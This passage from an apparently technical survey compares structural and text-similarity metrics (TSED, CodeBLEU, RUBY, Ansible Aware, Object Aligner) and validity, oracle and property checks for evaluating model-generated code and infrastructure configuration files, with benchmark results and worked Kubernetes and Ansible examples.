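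Choosing which part of the tree to compare has an even larger effect. *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (2026) compares vulnerable functions with benign ones and reports an average similarity of 0.27 by edit distance over whole trees, but 0.82 when only edits near the patch count. The average was 0.94 by Jaccard similarity, which is the share of elements that two sets have in common and ignores nesting and order. A structural similarity of 0.8 therefore means little unless the reader knows how it was computed.

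### How well TSED predicts correct programs

Song and colleagues had GPT-3.5 solve programming tasks in six languages and ran the programs it wrote. For each metric, they searched for the cut-off score that best separated programs whose results matched the reference program's from the rest. The table shows how often each metric's cut-off classified programs correctly.

| Language | Programs that were correct | TSED | BLEU | Jaccard |
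|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 68.4% | 60.6% | 61.5% | 62.5% |
| Java | 65.5% | 65.0% | 57.6% | 60.2% |
| JavaScript | 68.1% | 60.0% | 52.7% | 58.9% |
| TypeScript | 66.4% | 58.2% | 55.5% | 57.1% |
| Ruby | 64.3% | 53.1% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Kotlin | 55.7% | 68.2% | 64.6% | 65.3% |

TSED beats BLEU in five of the six languages. But calling every program correct would be more accurate than TSED in every language except Kotlin, as the first column of figures shows. This comparison is a little harsh, because the researchers probably chose the cut-offs to maximise the F1 score rather than accuracy, and F1 gives more weight to catching the wrong programs. Still, TSED seems to be a modest improvement on BLEU and a poor judge of individual programs.

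TSED is better suited to questions about structure itself. *Code Roulette* (2025) uses it to measure how much a model's code changes when the wording of the request changes. TSED gave a clearer signal than BLEU for this purpose, but *Code Roulette* states that the score does not measure functional correctness.

### The four terms of CodeBLEU

CodeBLEU, the best-known composite score, is a weighted sum:

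$$\text{CodeBLEU}=\alpha\,\text{BLEU}+\beta\,\text{BLEU}_{\text{weighted}}+\gamma\,\text{Match}_{\text{tree}}+\delta\,\text{Match}_{\text{flow}}$$

The usual weights are 0.25 each. The terms work as follows:

- BLEU is the ordinary n-gram score.
- Weighted BLEU looks only at single tokens and counts keywords such as `int` and `return` five times as much as other tokens.
- The tree match is the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the candidate, after the removal of all leaves, so that names do not matter.
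- The data-flow match records where each variable gets its value, renames the variables by order of appearance, and gives the share of the reference's links that the candidate also has.

*CodeBLEU* works through the two small programs, one broken and one correct, whose BLEU scores are almost the same.

| Term | Broken program | Correct program, variable renamed |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 75.43 | 75.71 |
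| Weighted BLEU | 74.91 | 76.46 |
| Tree match | 61.90 (13 of 21 subtrees) | 100 |
| Data-flow match | 66.67 (2 of 3 links) | 100 |
| CodeBLEU | 69.73 | 88.04 |

The two programs' scores differ by more than 30 points on the structural terms and by less than two on the text terms. Because the text terms carry half the weight, the CodeBLEU gap is only 18 points, and the correct program loses 12 points over one variable name. The paper recommends weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, which would give scores of 66.5 and 95.2 and widen the gap to 29 points.

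Shifting the weight to structure makes the score less sensitive to some serious errors. The tree match ignores the leaves of the syntax tree, which include numbers and operators such as `!=`, and the data-flow match tracks only variables. The two Fibonacci functions that differ in `n <= 0` and `n == 0` would therefore get full marks on both structural terms. Only the text terms would differ, and they deduct very little for a single token.

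The data-flow match does catch a wrong variable. In another example from the paper, a function that averages an array returns `x` instead of `y`. BLEU is 95.47 and the tree match is 100, but the data flow differs. The data-flow match makes up only a quarter of the total, so CodeBLEU would stay above 70 even if that term fell to 0.

### Evidence for and against CodeBLEU

The main evidence in its favour is the comparison with ten human judges, which covered three or four systems per task.

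| Score | Writing methods | Translation | Bug fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.967 | 0.940 | 0.923 |
| Text exact match | 0.912 | 0.968 | 0.999 |
| Tree match alone | 0.985 | 0.977 | 0.967 |
| CodeBLEU, equal weights | 0.977 | 0.970 | 0.979 |
| CodeBLEU, recommended weights | 0.981 | 0.975 | 0.980 |

CodeBLEU correlates better than BLEU on all three tasks, but with so few systems these differences are very weak evidence that it is the better metric. They also don't show that combining the component scores helps, since the tree match alone did better than CodeBLEU on two tasks and text exact match did better on the third.

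Larger studies of single outputs are less favourable. In the decompilation study by Näumann and colleagues, CodeBLEU did not track correctness on unoptimised code. On optimised code its correlation was about twice BLEU's, so the structural terms seem to add something there. In the study of surface bias, however, Ebrahim and Joy report that CodeBLEU rose strongly with surface similarity on a benchmark of 3,117 pairs of Python programs, labelled by running them on many generated inputs. This is unsurprising, because half of the score is text overlap.

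### RUBY and graph edit distance

Tran and colleagues, who had found BLEU inadequate for evaluating translated C#, proposed a score called RUBY. It compares *program dependence graphs*, whose edges show which parts of a program depend on which others. If a graph cannot be built, RUBY compares syntax trees, and if the code does not parse, it compares tokens. For graphs, it uses *graph edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of nodes and edges that turns one graph into the other. Computing this distance exactly is NP-hard, so RUBY approximates it, divides it by the combined size of the two graphs and subtracts the result from 1.

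Deeper comparisons agreed better with the developer's grades. Across three translation systems, the correlations were 0.53 to 0.69 for tokens, 0.73 to 0.82 for trees and 0.82 to 0.93 for graphs. These figures cover different sets of outputs, though, because graphs existed for only 75 to 239 of the 375 outputs per system. The average correlation was 0.775 for RUBY as a whole and 0.583 for BLEU.

Because of this fallback, RUBY makes a more superficial comparison when the code is worse. The translated method with the misplaced brace does not parse, so RUBY compares tokens. If every punctuation mark is a token, the method differs from the reference by two edits in 19 tokens and scores 0.89. A correct method with a different structure could easily score lower.

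### Ansible Aware

For configuration, partial credit can follow the nesting of the file. Pujar and colleagues could not run their generated tasks, since a typical one installs software on several remote machines. They wanted a number that reflects how much a user would have to change, and designed a score called Ansible Aware:

1. Ignore each task's `name`, which is only a description.
2. Replace short module names with full ones, so `apt` becomes `ansible.builtin.apt`, and convert the old `key=value` syntax into a mapping.
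3. For every key in the reference, average a score for the key and a score for its value. A missing key gets 0.
4. If the value is itself a mapping or a list, compute its score by averaging over its entries in the same way.
5. Average the results for the whole task.

Modules that do nearly the same job, such as `copy` and `template`, earn part of the key score. Suppose the reference installs the web server nginx:

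```yaml
- name: Install nginx
  ansible.builtin.apt:
    name: nginx
    state: present
  become: true
```

A model writes this instead:

```yaml
- name: Set up the web server
  apt: name=nginx state=absent
  become: true
```

The differences in description, module name and syntax rightly don't lower the score. The parameter `name` scores 1, and `state` scores 0.5 because its key is correct but its value is wrong. Their average is 0.75, and averaging that with the module name's score of 1 gives 0.875. `become`, which runs the task with administrator rights, also scores 1, so the whole task scores 0.94, even though `state=absent` makes Ansible uninstall nginx.

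Keys that the candidate adds don't affect the score. Pujar and colleagues argue that a user can delete a surplus line more easily than write a missing one, and they planned to look into a penalty. Their argument is reasonable when a person reviews each suggestion, but an added `when: false` makes Ansible skip the task, and the score would still be 1. The rule also rewards hedging. A model could include both `apt` and `dnf` in one task and get full marks for whichever is right for the server, although Ansible refuses to run a task with two modules.

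Mehta, Rawool and colleagues (2023), in *Automated DevOps Pipeline Generation for Code Repositories using Large Language Models*, built a similar score for GitHub workflows called DevOps Aware. It compares only the steps that build and test the software, using exact match for some keys and BLEU for others, and averages the results. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.61 on a sample of 324 workflows. They scored only workflows with valid syntax. GPT-4 averaged 0.60 and GPT-3.5 averaged 0.55, but 97% of GPT-4's workflows were valid and only 78% of GPT-3.5's. Counting invalid workflows as 0 would lower the averages to about 0.58 and 0.43, tripling the gap.

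### Wildcard match

Xu and colleagues allow for acceptable variation by labelling values in each reference file. A value without a label must match exactly, a value labelled with a list must match one of its entries, and a value labelled as a wildcard can match anything. The score is the *intersection over union* of the generated and reference files, which is the number of elements they share divided by the number that occur in either.

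Suppose each value, together with its path in the file, counts as one element. The reference Service has six. Candidate B shares five of them and has a different sixth, so it scores 5/7, or 0.71. Candidate C shares five and adds two wrong ones, a null `selector` and a stray `app`, so it scores 5/8, or 0.63. Unlike Ansible Aware, this score penalises additions. Candidate D is correct but scores 6/7, or 0.86, because it spells out the default `protocol: TCP`.

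In this small file, the working candidate still scores higher than the broken ones. In a longer file it might not, because a single fatal error lowers the score less as the file grows. With 40 values, a file with one wrong port scores 39/41, or 0.95, while a correct file that spells out three defaults scores 40/43, or 0.93.

Wildcard labels can also give too much credit when two values have to agree. A Kubernetes Deployment has a selector that must match the labels in its own Pod template. Someone writing a reference might reasonably mark both as wildcards, since the specific value doesn't matter. A candidate with `app: web` in the selector and `app: api` in the template would then get full marks, even though Kubernetes would reject it.

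### Object Aligner

Drchal's Object Aligner puts such decisions in a schema instead of in the reference files. The schema's author can set a weight and a comparison method for each field, and chooses whether order matters for each list. The program pairs items in unordered lists to maximise their total similarity. It aligns ordered lists from left to right and penalises gaps.

The schema can also declare that some fields are identifiers and that others refer to them. The program then matches the candidate's identifiers to the reference's and checks every reference to them through that mapping. The renamed Terraform resources discussed earlier pose the same matching problem. Drchal generated 100 graphs of people and companies and renumbered each one five times. All 500 copies scored exactly 1 with the mapping, but averaged 0.74 when identifiers were compared by value. The mapping is an approximation,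 so in unusual graphs the program may pair the wrong records and give too low a score.

Even when a comparison is faithful, damage may lower the score very little. When Drchal redirected eight references in a graph to the wrong records, the score fell only from 1.00 to 0.93.

Drchal's worked example shows how much the score depends on the weights. The reference describes six people, their mentorships, a meeting agenda and a period of years. The candidate, which scores 0.77, leaves out one person, puts the agenda in the wrong order with a typing error, and gives 2026 instead of 2025 as the final year. Leaving out the person lowers the score by 0.042 and being one year off lowers it by 0.062, though few readers would say that the year matters more. The year has a larger effect because the four parts of the file have equal weight, and one person is a sixth of one part while the final year is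 half of another.

The default comparison for numbers is also a judgement. It gives 1/(1 + d) for two numbers that differ by d, so port 8081 gets half credit when the expected port is 8080. That makes sense for a quantity such as the number of replicas, but a port that is off by one is wrong. Candidate B scores 0.97 overall with the default and 0.94 if numbers must match exactly. If `spec` also counts five times as much as each other top-level key, the score falls to 0.84.

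These choices matter most when the score is a training target. Drchal used Object Aligner to guide a program that rewrites prompts for a task where a model puts items in order. Prompts optimised for a score that ignored order reached only 0.39 to 0.59 when order counted, compared with 0.81 to 0.98 for prompts optimised for the order-sensitive score.

### The manifests under four scores

The last row of this table is the database Service that BLEU scored at 0.44. It is valid, but its name, label and ports are wrong. The Ansible Aware column applies Ansible Aware's averaging rule to Kubernetes keys, and Object Aligner runs with its default settings.

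| Candidate | Does what the user asked? | TSED | Wildcard match | Ansible Aware's rule | Object Aligner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: keys reordered | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: wrong target port | No | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| C: indentation lost | No | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| D: explicit `protocol: TCP` | Yes | 0.90 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Service for a database | No | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

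All four scores rank Candidate A first, which none of the text-overlap scores did. But TSED and Object Aligner rank the broken Candidate B above the correct Candidate D, so no cut-off on either score separates working files from broken ones. Ansible Aware's rule gives the database Service 0.91, because it gives half the credit for an entry when the key is correct, even if the value is wrong, and all Services have the same keys. Wildcard match handles this case best, since it counts only values.

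Drchal describes Object Aligner's score as ordinal, not calibrated. A higher number should mean a closer match, but 0.51 does not mean that half the answer is correct. If an error in certain fields would be fatal, such as a port or `state: absent`, an evaluator can require those fields to match exactly and use the graded score only to compare the candidates that pass.

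## Text and structural scores measured on generated configuration

On the handmade Kubernetes manifests, structural exact match agreed with the cluster's results far better than BLEU did. Researchers have since scored tens of thousands of configuration files written by models, with less clear results. Most of them could not run the files, so they mainly compared the scores with each other.

### How many working files structural match finds

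In 2023, Xu and colleagues gave 12 models 1,011 problems and scored the answers by text, by structure and by running the files with the benchmark's unit tests. The problems are 337 originals, mostly about Kubernetes, each written in full English, abbreviated English and Chinese. The table shows five of the models. Wildcard match is the partial-credit score that accepts any value wherever the reference marks the value as free to vary.

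| Model | BLEU | Text exact match | Structural exact match | Wildcard match | Unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.092 | 0.198 | 0.641 | 0.515 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.612 | 0.075 | 0.154 | 0.601 | 0.412 |
| Llama-2-70b | 0.355 | 0.000 | 0.020 | 0.276 | 0.085 |
| WizardCoder-34b | 0.238 | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.230 | 0.056 |
| Llama-2-7b | 0.289 | 0.000 | 0.009 | 0.177 | 0.027 |

GPT-4 passed 521 of the 1,011 tests. About 93 of its answers had the same text as the reference and about 200 had the same structure, so parsing more than doubled the number of matches. Even if all 200 passed their tests, structural match accepted only 38% of the working answers (0.198/0.515) and rejected about 320 that also worked.

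The paper does not describe how those answers differ from their references. Many probably spell out a default or use a different name or software version, since structural match ignored the marks for values that may vary. Some may have faults that the tests missed, because the test scripts average 13 lines and the reference files average 28. So the true share may be somewhat above 38%, but weak tests are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

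The share also differs between models, at 37% for GPT-3.5 and 24% for Llama-2-70b. As a result, structural match overstates GPT-4's lead over Llama-2-70b, since GPT-4 passed six times as many tests but had ten times as many structural matches. BLEU understates the lead, with GPT-4 scoring less than twice as high as Llama. Many of Llama's failures were valid YAML files for the right kind of object, which get a lot of partial credit even though they don't work.

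### Which model is better

BLEU ranks two models in the table in the wrong order. Llama-2-7b has a higher BLEU score than WizardCoder-34b, a model trained for code (0.289 vs. 0.238), but it has a lower structural match score and passed fewer tests (27 vs. 57).

The gaps behind this reversal are small. On structural match, the two models are only about four answers apart (13 and 9). The gap in tests passed is larger, at 30, but three wordings of one problem are not independent evidence. Most of that gap comes from the abbreviated questions, where WizardCoder passed 31 tests and Llama passed 9. On the original wording, WizardCoder passed 24 and Llama 13, a difference that chance could just about explain. On the Chinese questions, Llama was ahead, 5 to 2.

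The 12 models form 66 pairs. Going by the published averages, structural match orders three pairs differently from the unit tests, BLEU and wildcard match about six each, and text exact match about 20. For the first three scores, every such pair includes at least one model that passed fewer than 3% of the tests, so these differences don't mean much.

Text exact match did badly for another reason. Llama-2-70b came fourth on the unit tests and had about 20 structural matches, but none of them matched the reference's text. Presumably it formats YAML differently from the references. Several much weaker models, including one that passed only 12 tests, ranked above it because they occasionally reproduced the references' layout.

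BLEU can rank two models correctly but understate the difference between them. GPT-4 scored 1.7 points higher than GPT-3.5 on a 100-point scale, a gap that a careful reader would ignore, but it passed 104 more tests.

Because the tests took hours and the other scores took seconds, Xu and colleagues also tried to predict the test results by training a classifier on the text and structural scores of more than 4,000 answers. To imitate the arrival of a new model, they left out one model at a time, trained on the other 11 and predicted the missing model's pass rate. The predicted ranking was mostly right, except for WizardCoder-34b and Code Llama 7B. Most predicted pass rates were off by 5% to 30% of the true value, and the worst was off by 80%. GPT-3.5's pass rate is only 20% below GPT-4's, so a typical error could reverse their order.

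Wildcard match was the classifier's most useful input. BLEU and edit distance also influenced the predictions, but the researchers describe them as noisy. The classifier learned from models from 2023, so it may be less accurate on newer ones.

### Ansible tasks that nobody ran

Pujar and colleagues scored generated Ansible tasks by their similarity to a reference and by whether they satisfied the Ansible schema. They could not run the tasks, so they had no test results to compare with these scores. The table gives some of their 2023 results, in points out of 100. Ansible Aware is their partial-credit score, and the Wisdom models are their own.

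| Model | Exact match | BLEU | Ansible Aware | Schema-valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-NL, 350M parameters | 1.7 | 25.0 | 6.2 | 71.3 |
| CodeGen-Mono, 350M | 6.4 | 34.2 | 34.2 | 82.4 |
| CodeGen-Multi, 6B | 8.0 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 85.8 |
| Wisdom-Ansible, 350M | 4.6 | 39.5 | 48.0 | 95.1 |
| Wisdom-Ansible-Multi, 350M | 7.4 | 46.6 | 54.5 | 96.6 |
| Codex | 13.7 | 50.4 | 55.0 | 88.8 |

CodeGen-NL and CodeGen-Mono are the same size, but CodeGen-NL was trained mainly on ordinary text and CodeGen-Mono on far more code. CodeGen-NL scores 9 points lower on BLEU and 28 points lower on Ansible Aware. That leaves it with nearly three quarters of CodeGen-Mono's BLEU score but less than a fifth of its Ansible Aware score. BLEU probably gives it credit for words and punctuation that most Ansible files share, while Ansible Aware gives no credit for a missing key. CodeGen-NL's output still satisfied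 the schema 71% of the time, so much of it was presumably valid Ansible for a different task from the one requested.

The 6B CodeGen-Multi and Wisdom-Ansible have almost the same BLEU score. CodeGen-Multi scores higher on exact match, but Wisdom-Ansible scores 9 points higher on Ansible Aware. The larger gap seems more believable, but somebody would have to run the tasks to find out which score is right.

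The schema check does not test whether a task works either, since a valid task can do the wrong thing. It can also reject a working task, because the schema is stricter than Ansible and excludes some older forms that Ansible still accepts. The researchers did not filter their references by the schema, so even an exact copy of a reference can fail the check.

The paper reports two different Ansible Aware scores for Codex. The table gives 55.01, half a point above the best Wisdom model, but the text gives 48.78, about six points below it. Codex also has by far the most exact matches, and Pujar and colleagues suspect that it had already seen much of their data. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether Codex or the Wisdom model is better.

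Exact match also depends on how much of the answer the context reveals. One fine-tuned model reproduced 5% of the references when it wrote the first task of a file from a description alone, and 46% when it could see the earlier part of a playbook. Its schema validity hardly changed, at 96.5% and 98.8%. Exact-match rates are comparable only if the models had the same context.

Pimparkhede, Kammakomati and colleagues (2024), in *DocCGen*, kept Ansible Aware and the schema check but dropped exact match because the keys of an Ansible module can come in any order. This is a valid objection to text exact match but not to structural exact match. They kept exact match for Bash commands, although a command's options can often be reordered too.

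Their system searches the documentation for the right Ansible module and then restricts what the model may write. In one experiment, they made Code Llama 34B start with the module the search found. The model then had the right module about three times as often, and Ansible Aware rose from 3.5 to 7.4, but schema validity fell from 20% to 13%. When they also restricted the keys to those in the module's documentation, schema validity rose to 66%. Ansible Aware reached only 16, so the output was mostly valid but still had little in common with the references.

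### Similarity, validity and usefulness in build workflows

Ghaleb's 2026 study covers far more files and includes human judgement. Its benchmark, Doc2CI, has 3,363 pairs of a description and a reference file, taken from the official documentation of four build services. Sixteen models wrote 53,808 files. None of the models was newer than GPT-4.1, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do. The relationships between the scores are more likely to hold for newer models.

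Of all the files, 97.1% loaded as a YAML mapping and 70.8% satisfied the service's schema. No model matched more than 3.1% of the references exactly. The paper uses a form of structural exact match but does not list its canonicalisation rules, so readers can't tell whether writing out a default or reordering a list of triggers counts as a difference.

A researcher also graded 385 of the files, spread evenly across the models. A file counted as usable if it did what the documentation described, or would after a trivial edit, even if it differed from the reference. Of these files, 41.3% were usable, 31.7% needed a real fix and 27.0% were unusable. A second researcher independently graded 77 of the files, and the two agreed well.

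The exact-match rate averages about 1.4% over the 16 models. Structural match therefore found at most about 3.4% of the usable files, far below the 38% of working answers it found for GPT-4 on the cloud problems.

Doc2CI's main similarity score compares the *embeddings* of two files, which are lists of numbers that a small language model produces and that are meant to represent each file's meaning. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, so it is 1 if they point in the same direction. The other similarity scores, including BLEU and tree edit similarity, ranked the models in a broadly similar order, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.92.

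| Service | Embedding similarity | Schema-valid | Usable, in the graded sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 0.641 | 66.6% | 53.0% |
| Travis CI | 0.640 | 83.0% | 56.0% |
| GitLab CI | 0.586 | 73.0% | 27.1% |
| CircleCI | 0.550 | 56.3% | 26.7% |

GitHub Actions and Travis CI have the same similarity score, but their schema validity differs by 16 points. Schema validity can also be misleading. GitLab files satisfied their schema more often than GitHub Actions files did, but were usable only half as often. Models tended to write a plausible, generic GitLab workflow that left out the keyword the task was about, which a schema check cannot detect. Of the 560 problems noted in the graded files, 60% were misreadings or omissions and only 13% were invalid output.

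Models with more than 15 billion parameters produced usable files 47% of the time, compared with 35% for models with 7 to 8 billion, but their average similarity was only slightly higher, at 0.62 compared with 0.59. The difference in usable files is uncertain because each model had only about 24 graded files.

Similarity and schema validity disagreed most for GPT-4o on GitHub Actions. It had the highest similarity of all 16 models, at 0.675, but only 17.2% of its files satisfied the schema. GPT-4.1 had the second-highest similarity, and 94.8% of its files were valid.

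Ghaleb treats GPT-4o's similarity as consistent with an earlier result. *Can LLMs Write CI?* (Ghaleb and Rathnayake, 2025) tested six models on 1,318 examples from the GitHub Actions documentation, and GPT-4o scored 0.69 for similarity with 3% perfect matches. The match rates agree, since GPT-4o matched 2.6% of the GitHub references in Doc2CI. The similarity scores aren't comparable, because the earlier one was computed from weighted word counts and the later one from embeddings.

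In the earlier study, the models had similar structural scores, with a tree edit similarity of 0.66 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for Code Llama. When Ghaleb and Rathnayake read 90 of GPT-4o's files, they found omitted caching, generic placeholders where the task required a specific field, and unrequested steps. They also found renamed jobs and steps, which are usually harmless but prevent an exact match.

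### Reversals when models translate workflows

Translating an existing file leaves a model less freedom, so its output should be easier to compare with a reference. Hossain and Ghaleb had models convert the build configurations of 153 projects from Travis CI to GitHub Actions and compared the results with translations by two researchers. The table also shows how many files passed a linter, a program that checks a workflow against GitHub Actions' rules.

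| Model | CrystalBLEU | Loads as YAML | Passes the linter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no examples in the prompt | 0.29 | 28.1% | 14.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three examples | 0.42 | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B, no examples | 0.44 | 98.7% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o, three examples | 0.59 | 99.4% | 90.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuned | 0.74 | 100% | 89.3% |

Adding three examples raised Llama's CrystalBLEU by 13 points but left almost none of its output valid, so an evaluator using only CrystalBLEU would have concluded that the examples helped. The model had copied the format of the examples. Across both directions of translation, 96% of its invalid answers contained Markdown code fences and an introductory sentence. Extracting the file before parsing would probably have made many of these answers valid.

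The fine-tuned Gemma model is 15 points ahead of GPT-4o on CrystalBLEU but slightly behind on the linter. It was trained on translations by the same two researchers who wrote the references, so part of its lead may come from learning their style.

Hossain and Ghaleb then tried the fine-tuned model on 30 other projects and ran the translated configurations on the real services. Nine worked on the first attempt, including 3 of the 15 translated to GitHub Actions and 6 of the 15 translated to Travis CI. CrystalBLEU had been higher for GitHub Actions (0.74 against 0.65), but with so few projects, this reversal could easily be due to chance.

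### References that are only fragments

GPT-4o's result on GitHub Actions has more to do with the references than with the model. Documentation explains one keyword at a time, so many Doc2CI references are fragments of a file. One of them is a single line, which removes all permissions from the workflow's access token:

```yaml
permissions: {}
```

A complete workflow with the same setting might look like this:

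```yaml
on: push
permissions: {}
jobs:
  build:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - run: echo "done"
```

The fragment fails GitHub's schema because a workflow needs a trigger and at least one job. The complete file passes and could run as is, but its structural exact match score is 0. On this task, GPT-4o wrote the fragment and got a similarity near 1, while two Code Llama models put the same line in a full workflow and scored near 0.

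The prompt asked for a minimal and valid configuration. GPT-4o wrote fragments in 80% of its GitHub Actions answers, and GPT-4.1 did so in 2%. GPT-4o's schema validity of 17.2% therefore doesn't mean that it got the other tasks wrong. Someone who wanted a line to paste into an existing workflow would prefer the fragment. On CircleCI, GPT-4o wrote complete files that were mostly valid, but it fell to ninth place on similarity.

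Partial credit solves this problem only if the score ignores additions. The complete workflow above would score 1 under Ansible Aware's rule, because it contains everything in the reference. It would score 1/4 under intersection over union, because three of its four values are extra. But a score that ignores additions can leave a harmful extra line unpenalized, and it does not help when the reference is complete and the candidate is a fragment.

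Ghaleb looked for descriptions on which one model scored very high and another very low, and examined a sample of 86. In 51 of them (59%), the best-scoring model wrote about as much of the file as the reference contained, while the others wrote too much or too little. In another 15, the reference was not a build workflow. Some CircleCI references, for example, were settings for installing CircleCI's own server. Only 18 cases (21%) came from plainly broken output, such as prose or a placeholder. The sample consists of extreme cases, and two researchers classified them together, so there is no independent check on their labels.

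In a few cases, a perfect score was impossible. One section of the GitHub documentation has two examples of a workflow passing secrets to another workflow. The first passes all the secrets and the second passes only one. Doc2CI treats them as two tasks with the same description. The models ran with settings that make them give the same answer to the same description, so each model could match at most one of the two references.

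### Training a model on fragments

Fine-tuning on such references teaches a model to write fragments. Ghaleb fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on four fifths of the descriptions and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every description had been used for testing.

| Version of the model | Embedding similarity | Exact match | Loads as a mapping | Schema-valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
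| Original | 0.627 | 1.9% | 95.5% | 81.0% |
| Fine-tuned | 0.779 | 17.3% | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| Fine-tuned, with one repair attempt | 0.727 | 8.1% | 98.6% | 87.9% |

Exact match rose ninefold and schema validity fell by 24 points. A 7-billion-parameter version changed in the same way. The larger model's schema validity on GitHub Actions fell from 70.2% to 22.0%, because the references there often lack triggers and jobs. On Travis CI, where even short references are usually valid files, it fell only from 91.4% to 86.8%. Incomplete references may also explain some of the drop in files that load as a mapping, since a bare list of steps, for example, is valid YAML but not a mapping.

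In the last row of the table, the fine-tuned model received the schema's error message for each invalid file and had one chance to correct it. Validity recovered, but the exact-match rate fell by 9.2 points, or about 305 files. The repair step changed only files that failed the schema, so the files that stopped matching must have had references that also fail it. At least 9% of the references are therefore invalid.

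Nobody graded the fine-tuned model's output by hand, so it is unclear whether users would find it better or worse. A developer who chose the version with the most exact matches would get the fewest valid files.

The fragments seem to cause this, rather than fine-tuning itself. When Pujar and colleagues fine-tuned Wisdom-Ansible-Multi, exact match rose from 7.4% to 29.4% and schema validity from 96.6% to 98.0%. Their references were whole tasks and small playbooks, which the Ansible schema can accept on their own.

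Complete references can also be faulty. Hossain and Ghaleb started with 251 projects that had configurations for both Travis CI and GitHub Actions. In many projects, the two files were written at different times, sometimes years apart, and no longer did the same thing. Hossain and Ghaleb therefore had new references written for 153 projects picked at random from the 251.

| System | CrystalBLEU, original references | CrystalBLEU, new references |
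|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, three examples | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| CIMig, an older rule-based converter | 0.18 | 0.19 |

GPT-4o's score rose by 22 points with the new references, while CIMig's hardly changed. With the outdated references, GPT-4o's lead over CIMig was only about half as large, even though CIMig's output failed to load as YAML 94% of the time.

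## Validity checks and execution when several answers are correct

Even a complete, up-to-date reference records only one answer, and many requests allow several. Yang and colleagues built a benchmark around this problem by rewriting detailed Terraform tasks as vague requests. One original task specifies a routing policy that splits users between two copies of a database. The rewritten version describes a database that is slow for users in other regions and a need for faster reads worldwide. Routed copies would solve that, but so might a cache near the users or a database service that spans regions. These designs contain different resources, so no canonicalisation rule should make them equal.

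An evaluator can either make the request more precise or accept more answers. Yang and colleagues made the request more precise by letting the model under test ask yes-or-no questions, which another model answered from the reference. With GPT-4o-mini, structural similarity to the reference rose from 49% after five questions to only 55% after fifteen.

### Edits with one correct result

Some requests are precise from the start. If a user asks for `spec.replicas` to be 5 in the Deployment called `api`, the correct output is the existing file with that one value replaced. A program can work this out from the original file, so nobody has to write a reference. Let D be the parsed original, p the path of the field, v the new value and O the parsed output. The edit is correct exactly when

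$$O = D[p \leftarrow v]$$

where the right-hand side means D with the value at p replaced by v.

Davineni applied this idea to GitOps, a practice in which a team keeps its configuration in a version-controlled repository and software makes the cluster match it. The study's *oracle*, the program that decides whether an edit is correct, works as follows:

1. Parse the original and the edited file, and identify containers and similar list items by name instead of position.
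2. Check that the requested field has the new value and the right type, so that `5` and `"5"` differ.
3. Report any other changed field as collateral damage and any added structure as fabrication.
4. Record separately whether comments and layout survived, without changing the verdict.

Identifying the resource matters because a large manifest can contain the same lines in several resources. Changing `cpu: 100m` to `cpu: 200m` in one resource is wrong if the request was about another with the same surrounding lines. Davineni had Claude Sonnet 5 write 415 edits as diffs, which list the lines to remove and add, and applied them with the standard tool GNU patch in a tolerant mode. The tool applied 96.4% of the diffs without an error. The oracle check showed that 82.4% of the 415 edits were correct and 14.0% had changed the wrong thing. An evaluator who only checked whether the diff applied would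 have missed those errors.

Davineni checked 30 of the oracle's verdicts by hand and agreed with all of them, but a sample of 30 can't rule out an error rate of nearly 10%. About 80 of the 83 tasks edit the same file, so the models' percentages may not hold elsewhere.

Structural comparison comes close to a full correctness test here because the request determines every value in the output, so even a harmless addition is an error. If the user asked only for a new port, adding an explicit `protocol: TCP` line disobeys the request, although rejecting a Service written from scratch for the same line would be a false negative. The oracle does not test whether five replicas was a sensible choice, and Davineni leaves that judgment to a human reviewer.

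Less specific edit requests need another method. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues) uses tests to evaluate models' changes to existing code for AWS CDK, a toolkit for defining Amazon cloud resources.

### Accepting more than one answer

The simplest way to accept more answers is to write several references and accept a match with any of them. This works if there are only a few alternatives, but the number of references needed multiplies with each independent choice. Three fields with four acceptable values each give 64 possible files. Labelling each field in one reference with its accepted values takes only 12 entries, which is why Xu and colleagues label their references. However, labels on one reference can't cover correct answers that use a different design.

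A *property check* tests the requirements directly, without a reference. For the Service in the running example, it could look like this:

```python
def passes(objects):
    for obj in objects:
        if obj.get("kind") != "Service":
            continue
        spec = obj.get("spec", {})
        if spec.get("selector") != {"app": "web"}:
            continue
        for p in spec.get("ports", []):
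            if p.get("port") == 80 and p.get("targetPort", 80) == 8080:
                return True
    return False
```

The table compares this check with schema validation and with a test that creates the Service and sends it a web request. Candidates F and G are new. F is the reference with `protocol: UDP`, which does not carry ordinary web traffic. G has `targetPort: http`, which works here because we assume the Pods name port 8080 `http`.

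| Candidate | Works? | Schema validation | Property check | Web request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: keys reordered | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| B: wrong target port | No | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| C: indentation lost | No | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| D: explicit `protocol: TCP` | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| E: quoted target port | No | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| F: `protocol: UDP` | No | Pass | Pass | Fail |
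| G: named target port | Yes | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The property check handles the explicit default without a special rule. It wrongly accepts F because its author forgot about protocols, and wrongly rejects G because the author did not think of named ports. The accuracy of a property check is limited by its author's list of what can vary and what can't.

In *IaC-Eval*, Kon, Liu and colleagues wrote such checks for 458 Terraform tasks on Amazon's cloud. Terraform first turns the generated program into a plan, without creating any resources. The plan lists the resources the program would create and their dependencies. Open Policy Agent, a tool for enforcing rules on configurations, then tests the plan against a specification written for the task.

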